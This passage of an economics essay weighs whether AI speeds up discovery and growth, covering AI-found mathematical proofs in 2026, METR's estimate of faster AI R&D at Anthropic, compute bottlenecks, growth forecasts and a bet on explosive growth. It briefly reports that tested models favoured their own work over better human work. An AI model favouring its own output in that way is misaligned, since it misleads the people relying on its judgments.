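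A society could decide to use promising drugs before that check is complete, and many patients with a fatal disease would want to. They might benefit decades before the proof arrived. Amodei lists doubling the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the things AI might achieve within his 5 to 10 year period, but he adds in a footnote that we might not know by then that it had been achieved.

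## Mathematics and AI research as test cases

Mathematicians need time to think and a way to check their reasoning, but they don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to fall ill. AI researchers do need experiments, but they run them on computers, and many take only hours or days. If machine thinking can speed up any kind of discovery, it should do so in these two fields first. AI companies applied a great deal of machine thinking to both in 2026.

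### Ten thousand agents and a spinning fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Since 1934 mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 a proof by the company's AI agents that a smooth force can set a still fluid spinning in a vortex that shrinks inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. The fluid's speed grows without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

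OpenAI's staff started the agents on September 1. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other famous problems to this one, showed them that solution, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

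If all 10,000 agents had worked for all 88 hours, they would have done about a century of round-the-clock work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That would pay perhaps twenty or thirty more mathematicians for a year, and it seems unlikely that they would have settled the question in that time.

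People still contributed a lot. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed an unfashionable strategy of combining infinitely many harmless flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had made it work for frictionless fluids, but only with a messy outside force, whereas the prize problem required a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on their work. So did a rival effort by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models to solve related problems.

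OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumors of a breakthrough, which turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says nobody looked at their data, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

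### Proofs about what computers can't do

A skeptic could say that the Navier–Stokes problem was about to be solved anyway, but that is harder to say about VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how much arithmetic some calculations need.

For a square table of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Both are equally easy to calculate for small tables. Computers can also calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody had found a quick way to calculate the permanent. The conjecture is that none exists. More precisely, as *n* grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of a table with *n* rows must eventually exceed *n*², *n*³ and every other fixed power of *n*.

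Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds they reached. Anthropic's is the stronger of the two, and up to a constant in the exponent it can be written as

number of steps ≥ *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3)

The exponent grows with *n*, so the number of steps eventually outgrows any fixed power of *n*. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, which is far more, so the true number is still unknown.

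Other mathematicians had spent years on geometric complexity theory, an elaborate program aimed at a closely related question. Aaronson writes that neither proof uses it. Both take a more direct route and finish with diagonalization, a method he calls "the oldest trick in the book". So in this case the machines did more than complete the plan that people were already following.

Alpöge had used Anthropic's models a few days earlier to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the pattern of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at ten seconds a line would take a mathematician about 24 years of full-time work.

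Anthropic's next major result was much shorter, a five-page paper posted on December 2 (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*). The invariant subspace problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. The answer is no. An internal model found the counterexample, and the company's researchers then confirmed it.

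### What faster mathematics is worth

These results refute the no-gain claim for mathematics. Companies added an enormous amount of thinking and little else besides the computers to run it, and within a few months mathematicians had answers they had lacked for decades.

It is harder to say how much faster mathematics is moving overall, because companies choose famous problems with a clear right answer and have a strong incentive to publicize their successes. Many mathematicians also care less about whether a statement is true than about why. Buckmaster called the first AI proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". A computer can fully verify such a proof without helping anyone understand it. In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagines, but doesn't predict, a future in which AI far surpasses people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway.

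The results are much weaker evidence about the economy. Real fluids consist of molecules, so they can't reach infinite speed whatever the equations imply, and aircraft designers can keep using the equations. VP ≠ VNP shows that a quick method doesn't exist, which may save people from looking for one but doesn't give them anything new to use.

Even a better method can have little practical value. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna and two co-authors posted a faster way to find the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of towns, a problem computer scientists had worked on for decades. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best earlier method of the same kind took time proportional to the size of the network, multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly and is at most about 4 for any network people could build. Removing that factor is a major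 theoretical advance, but it is of almost no use to a cable company.

Useful applications may come later, as they have for older mathematics. But mathematics is unusual in needing no experiments, official permission or reorganized factories, so its pace of progress is a poor guide to fields that need all of them. Aaronson complains of people "hungry for AI denial" who will insist that the proofs must be wrong. Unlike Cowen, they doubt that AI can do the thinking.

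### Twice as fast at Anthropic

AI research is a more important test for the economy, because better AI could help with every other kind of work. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined private data on the company's models, computing power and staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With other developers'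 models included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup. If so, and if the contributions to the speedup are additive, then without that help Anthropic would have been working about 1.2 times as fast as before.

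GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* provides a rough check, reporting that in August 2026 AI was doing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. If people then had to do just 74 percent of the work on each project, the same staff could finish about 35 percent more projects. A larger speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the rest of their work. That is plausible, since the 26 percent excludes all work in which a person stayed closely involved, but it makes 80 percent seem like a high guess.

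The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it wouldn't necessarily settle the matter.

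We have some reasons to trust the evaluators. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR was also willing to disagree with the company, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The rising price of progress

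A laboratory can make faster progress and still get less for its money. If it makes twice as much progress this year as last year but spends four times as much on research, each unit of progress costs twice as much.

In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find this pattern in AI research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes their finding that AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of it has cost more. They also fit an economic model to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as they are in farming and chipmaking. This makes a runaway process less likely. Their work doesn't contradict METR, which measured the speed of progress rather than its cost.

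Running more copies of today's AI systems, by contrast, is quickly getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of any fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. Shulman's argument about copying skilled workers depends mainly on this trend, while the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on the cost of creating better systems, which is rising.

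The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. For example, if researchers made AI 10 percent better and the feedback had a fifth of the strength it needs, the better AI would help them add another 2 percent, then 0.4 percent, and the total gain would never exceed 12.5 percent. If the feedback were just strong enough to sustain itself, each round would add another 10 percent, and if it were any stronger, the rounds would keep getting bigger.

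When Naam wrote in September, he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. Garicano and Imas, as well as METR, have since found that it is, so that part of his case now looks weak. This doesn't refute his main argument, because a feedback loop could double the speed of AI progress and still fade out. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

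This dispute's economic importance is easy to exaggerate. In his introduction to Naam's post, Noah Smith says that AI will probably soon be far better than people at nearly everything, whether or not it improves itself explosively.

### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who pressed Cowen on many of these points, expected superintelligence to take most of a decade until he saw AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and two years later it solved Navier–Stokes. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

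Patel argues that AI research rewards the same strengths that machines show in mathematics. They try things with enormous persistence, combine ideas from neighboring fields, and improve fastest where a computer can check the results. Critics point out that AI has so far proved theorems without founding new branches of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas an AI company can use any trick that makes training cheaper or the model smarter, even if nobody knows why it works.

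He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, but a friend of his who works in AI thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already in circulation. It is much easier, though, to see which ideas belonged together once somebody has combined them.

The researcher Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a model can learn to score well on a measure without acquiring the ability behind it. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also reports that better data explains more of the progress in basic training since 2019 than better designs do. He thinks this supports his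 case, because most of the improvement came from filtering data and generating artificial data, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other subject.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gives Wu some support. Epoch tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

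GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of test results. METR's main estimate relies on Anthropic's version of that index. If two models with similar scores can differ this much at real work, then when scores grow twice as fast, useful ability might be growing considerably more or less than twice as fast.

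Patel can fairly answer that his argument isn't about Epoch's work. He agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and jokes that a system that solves Millennium Prize problems still can't edit his videos. His argument only requires models to become excellent at the narrow job of improving AI, after which their successors would learn the other jobs. But that job includes picking out the important findings, and Epoch's results suggest that the models are not yet good enough at this.

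### Computing power as a bottleneck

Checking a finished Lean proof usually takes little computing power. Checking whether a new training method works on the largest models means training one, which can occupy a huge data center for months. The need for such large experiments may therefore slow AI research but not mathematics. A million automated researchers would also need chips to run on, leaving fewer for experiments.

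Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. The estimate was about 2.6 when they counted all the computing power available for research, which implies that more thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. It fell to about zero when they instead counted how many experiments the companies could run at the size of the largest current models, which implies that extra researchers would be useless without extra chips.

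Data on the same purchases can support both answers because the largest models kept growing. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth of its earlier level relative to researchers' pay over several years, and companies respond by buying 100 times as much of it per researcher. Over the same period, the computing power needed to train the largest models also grows 100-fold.

| What counts as the input | Change in price relative to wages | Change in amount per researcher | Elasticity |
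|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | One-tenth | 100 times | 2 |
| Experiments the size of the largest models | 10 times | None | 0 |

The companies reacted strongly to a lower price if the unit is computing power. But the price of a full-sized experiment rose tenfold, and by that measure the companies didn't cut back at all, as though they had no substitute.

The right way to count depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If techniques that work on small models reliably work on large ones, a company with a fixed number of chips can test far more ideas by running smaller experiments, and clever researchers will get more out of each. If many techniques only work, or only fail, at full size, companies have to run full-size tests. Both happen, so the true value is probably between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had data from only four companies, and from years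 when nearly all the researchers were human.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if computing power and human labor stayed fixed. In the model, this requires better AI both to take over more research tasks and to get more research out of each chip on the tasks it has already taken over. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. Recent data suggest that AI is taking over tasks fast enough, but that the gains per chip are about at the threshold for sustained acceleration. Acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about the gains per chip accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty in the result.

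Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speedup over at least the next year. But Anthropic's supply of chips has been growing, so we can't tell from its experience how far automated researchers would get without more of them.

### More papers on fewer topics

Other sciences have used AI for much longer, mostly as a tool for analyzing data. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects more than a year earlier.

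Those comparisons probably exaggerate how much AI helped the scientists who used it. Ambitious, well-funded scientists are more likely to try new tools, and would have published more even without AI.

The team, which included James Evans, who also worked on the earlier study of crowded fields, then looked at science as a whole. They placed papers on a map, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how much of the map a group of papers covered. Research that used AI covered 4.6 percent less than research that didn't. Papers that built on research using AI also engaged with one another 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it gather in the same well-studied areas.

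A narrowing of less than 5 percent is small compared with a large rise in output, and may be worth accepting. It also comes mostly from people using tools on problems they chose, so it isn't evidence of what machines would study if they chose for themselves. But companies have shown a similar tendency in mathematics and AI research, concentrating on problems whose answers a computer can check. If that continues, extra thinking will speed up some fields enormously and do much less for those where data are scarce or success is hard to recognize.

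## What the two sides forecast, and why they have not converged

A growth forecast has to combine all of this, from quick proofs to slow clinical trials, into one number. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

The lowest forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. The forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is almost as low, while those from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the bank Goldman Sachs are higher. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculate growth of 18 percent a year if machines can do all human work within twenty years. Moll and Imas add figures from the AI industry. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold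 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30 percent "and beyond".

The table assumes that the economy would otherwise grow at 2 percent. It treats every estimate as a change in total output, although some are strictly estimates of total factor productivity or output per hour.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Economy after ten years (now = 100) | Nearest claim |
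|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2 percent | 122 | No-gain |
| Acemoglu | 2.07 percent | 123 | Small-gain, or less |
| Penn Wharton | 2.15 percent | 124 | Small-gain, or less |
| Cowen | 2.5 percent | 128 | Small-gain |
| OECD | 2.4 to 3.3 percent | 127 to 138 | Small-gain, or somewhat more |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5 percent | 141 | Between small-gain and large-gain |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5 percent | 148 to 163 | Between small-gain and large-gain |
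| Amodei | 10 to 15 percent | 259 to 405 | Large-gain |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 percent | 523 | Large-gain |
| Aschenbrenner | 30 percent or more | 1,379 or more | Large-gain |

None of these forecasters claims there would be no gain. Acemoglu comes closest, but he said even his own figure is "better than zero", and it is low mostly because he expects AI to do very little of the work. He assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that companies will find it worth automating 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He also assumes that AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost of each automated task, or about 15 percent of its total cost. Together, these assumptions give a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. If AI did every task with the same savings, the gain would be about 15 percent, or 1.4 percent a year.

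Several other low estimates reuse his method. The IMF's estimate for Europe has almost the same three inputs, and Penn Wharton uses the same 23 percent figure. The list therefore contains fewer than fourteen independent estimates.

The high numbers also need careful reading. Epoch AI's GATE model produces 30 percent annual growth by 2035, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally predict such growth in the United States over the next ten years. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though the number of doublings is unclear from the phrase. One doubling in the decade would require 7 percent annual growth, and two would require 15 percent.

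### A tournament that changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster began at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent. The institute then showed each group the other's arguments. It also rewarded people for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to study that group's best arguments.

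By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their forecast to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts were still at 25 percent. This raised the experts' figure from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

Forecasters in the tournament may not have converged because they had dozens of questions to answer and spent too little time on this one, but a follow-up study makes that explanation less likely. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI, and they spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize their opponents' main arguments to the opponents' satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge. The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about growth.

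Neither study shows the doubters' reasons. A superforecaster might have answered 2.5 percent because they thought AI would never be good enough, or because they thought even excellent AI wouldn't make the economy grow that fast.

### Growth if AI becomes very capable

A newer survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, does separate the two. They asked people for their overall forecast of American growth, and then for a forecast that assumed rapid AI progress. In this "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and matches them on cost and reliability. It can finish years of research in months or days.

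| Median forecast of yearly growth | Overall, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If AI progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent |

The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance. Even when they assumed it would happen, their median forecast was far below 10 percent, as was the AI experts'. Those experts came from AI companies and policy institutes, so Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent may not be typical even among people who work on AI.

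These economists' forecasts were still far from the no-gain claim. Their overall forecast already allows for some useful AI, so the better baseline is the survey's "slow" scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant. They expected output per hour to grow by 2 percent a year around 2050 if progress is slow and by 4 percent if it is rapid. That two-point difference is four times Cowen's half point. Total output would rise less because they also expected many people to stop working.

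Karger and colleagues then measured the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how AI of a given ability would affect growth accounted for 16.1 percent of the variation, while disagreement about how quickly AI would improve accounted for only 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

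This contradicts Cunningham's conclusion that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". Both could be right about the people they studied. Cunningham compared published estimates, and Acemoglu and Aschenbrenner clearly have very different kinds of AI in mind. Karger and colleagues compared people who had all read the same description of AI.

Only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the people most confident of explosive growth may be missing from the results. The survey website displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn the answers toward 2 percent.

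Another survey suggests that the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Korinek and colleagues asked American adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, then fed the answers into their model. The median answers matched the middle of their three scenarios. In that scenario, American GDP rises from about $31 trillion in January 2026 to $36.3 trillion four years later (Brown 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*), or about 4 percent a year. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth rate over roughly the same period, the median answer was 2.4 percent. The 4 percent is partly a product of the model, but people may also expect more from AI than they are willing to put into a growth forecast.

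### Weak arguments and starting beliefs

The economist Matt Clancy, who wrote the Asterisk essay, is a skeptic who has debated explosive growth for years. He thinks the two sides haven't converged because the arguments are weak. People start with beliefs formed over a lifetime, almost entirely by things unrelated to AI, and weak evidence shouldn't change those beliefs much.

Suppose both groups in the tournament see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who put the chance of explosive growth at 2.5 percent should move to about 5 percent, and someone at 25 percent should move to 40 percent. To bring the first person up to 25 percent, the evidence would have to be thirteen times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Economic models can't supply evidence that strong. As Clancy points out, Jones and Tonetti's model gives growth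 above 20 percent under some assumptions and business as usual under others, so readers can keep whichever assumptions they already found plausible.

Clancy admits that his explanation is partly circular, since an argument that persuades nobody is weak almost by definition. It also leaves out the fact that everyone in the tournament knew that dozens of well-informed people disagreed with them. That is normally a reason to move some way toward the other side. Neither group did, which suggests that neither trusted the other's judgment on this question.

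Cowen told Patel that he believes the AI experts about AI, and thinks most economists are "blind and asleep" to its promise. But he considers the AI experts "basically totally wrong" about how fast a new technology spreads, and sides with the people who study that. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. An engineer who has watched AI take over most of the coding at work has good evidence about software companies, but much less about hospitals.

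The two sides may also disagree because they are talking about different periods. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction in which AI is heading from its speed and scale, and many of the writers discussed here agree about the direction. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. This explains some of the spread in the table of forecasts, but not the disagreement in the tournament, where everyone had the same deadline.

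Forecasts can differ widely even when both sides assume very capable AI. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu both considered a world in which AI automates the vast majority of tasks. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent. Doubts about whether such AI will arrive can't explain that gap, though the sides might be imagining different kinds of AI.

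But "the vast majority of tasks" is still vague, and so is "most" tasks in the survey. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises to 100 times its original level with 90 tasks automated and to 10,000 times with 99. If Clancy pictured about 90 tasks and Besiroglu about 99, they could have agreed about the economics and still given very different answers. A survey about machines able to do every job, including the physical ones, would better test how much the two sides disagree about the value of thinking, but nobody seems to have run one.

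### Moll's bet

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho, who put up the largest stake, bet that American growth would not become explosive by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, who co-wrote the forecast of a century's progress in a decade, took the other side with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15 percent above its peak as of a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000.

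The comparison with the earlier peak excludes rebounds from recessions. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 within a year, it would have grown almost 16 percent but would be only 4 percent above the old peak.

At these odds, someone who cares only about the money should back explosive growth if they think its chance is above 20 percent. MacAskill could therefore take the bet while thinking he will probably lose, and Moll could take it while giving explosive growth a 10 percent chance. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok calls this a genuine disagreement and says he would side with Moll. Tabarrok also made the argument about the scarcity of geniuses that Patel put to Cowen, so one can believe that the world badly needs more intelligence and still expect growth to stay below 15 percent.

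If MacAskill won the bet, that would be very strong evidence against Cowen's forecast. A win for Moll would be much less informative, because he would win even if growth reached 12 percent, which would fit Amodei's forecast. He would also win if AI stopped improving next year, which would show nothing about the value of thinking.

### Interest rates and share prices

Cowen also appeals to financial markets. He told Patel in 2024 that interest rates and share prices looked "startlingly normal", so investors evidently weren't expecting very rapid growth.

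People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push interest rates up. Economists often summarize this as

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

A real interest rate is adjusted for inflation, and θ (theta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and θ is 1, the real interest rate is 3 percent when people expect 2 percent growth and 11 percent when they expect 10 percent growth.

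So normal interest rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence that they have ruled it out. If investors saw a 20 percent chance of 10 percent growth, and otherwise expected 2 percent, the rate would be roughly 4.6 percent. With a 2.5 percent chance, it would be 3.2 percent, only 0.2 points higher than if they were certain of 2 percent growth. Nobody could distinguish that difference from the effects of government borrowing and everything else that moves interest rates. Like the tournament, interest rates also mix doubts about AI with doubts about what AI would do. And many investors probably share the economists' starting beliefs, in which case interest rates add little to the economists' own forecasts.

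Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. In the example, the interest rate is always one percentage point above the growth rate, so if profits grow as fast as the economy, the two effects cancel and the overall level of share prices doesn't change.

Cowen has since challenged people who worry about the dangers of AI to name investments that follow from their view. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replies that such people mostly advised him to bet on AI's success, and that buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had paid off well. They had noticed something the market missed. But Nvidia's profits depend on how many chips companies buy, and companies can buy many before anyone knows whether those chips will make the rest of the economy grow faster.
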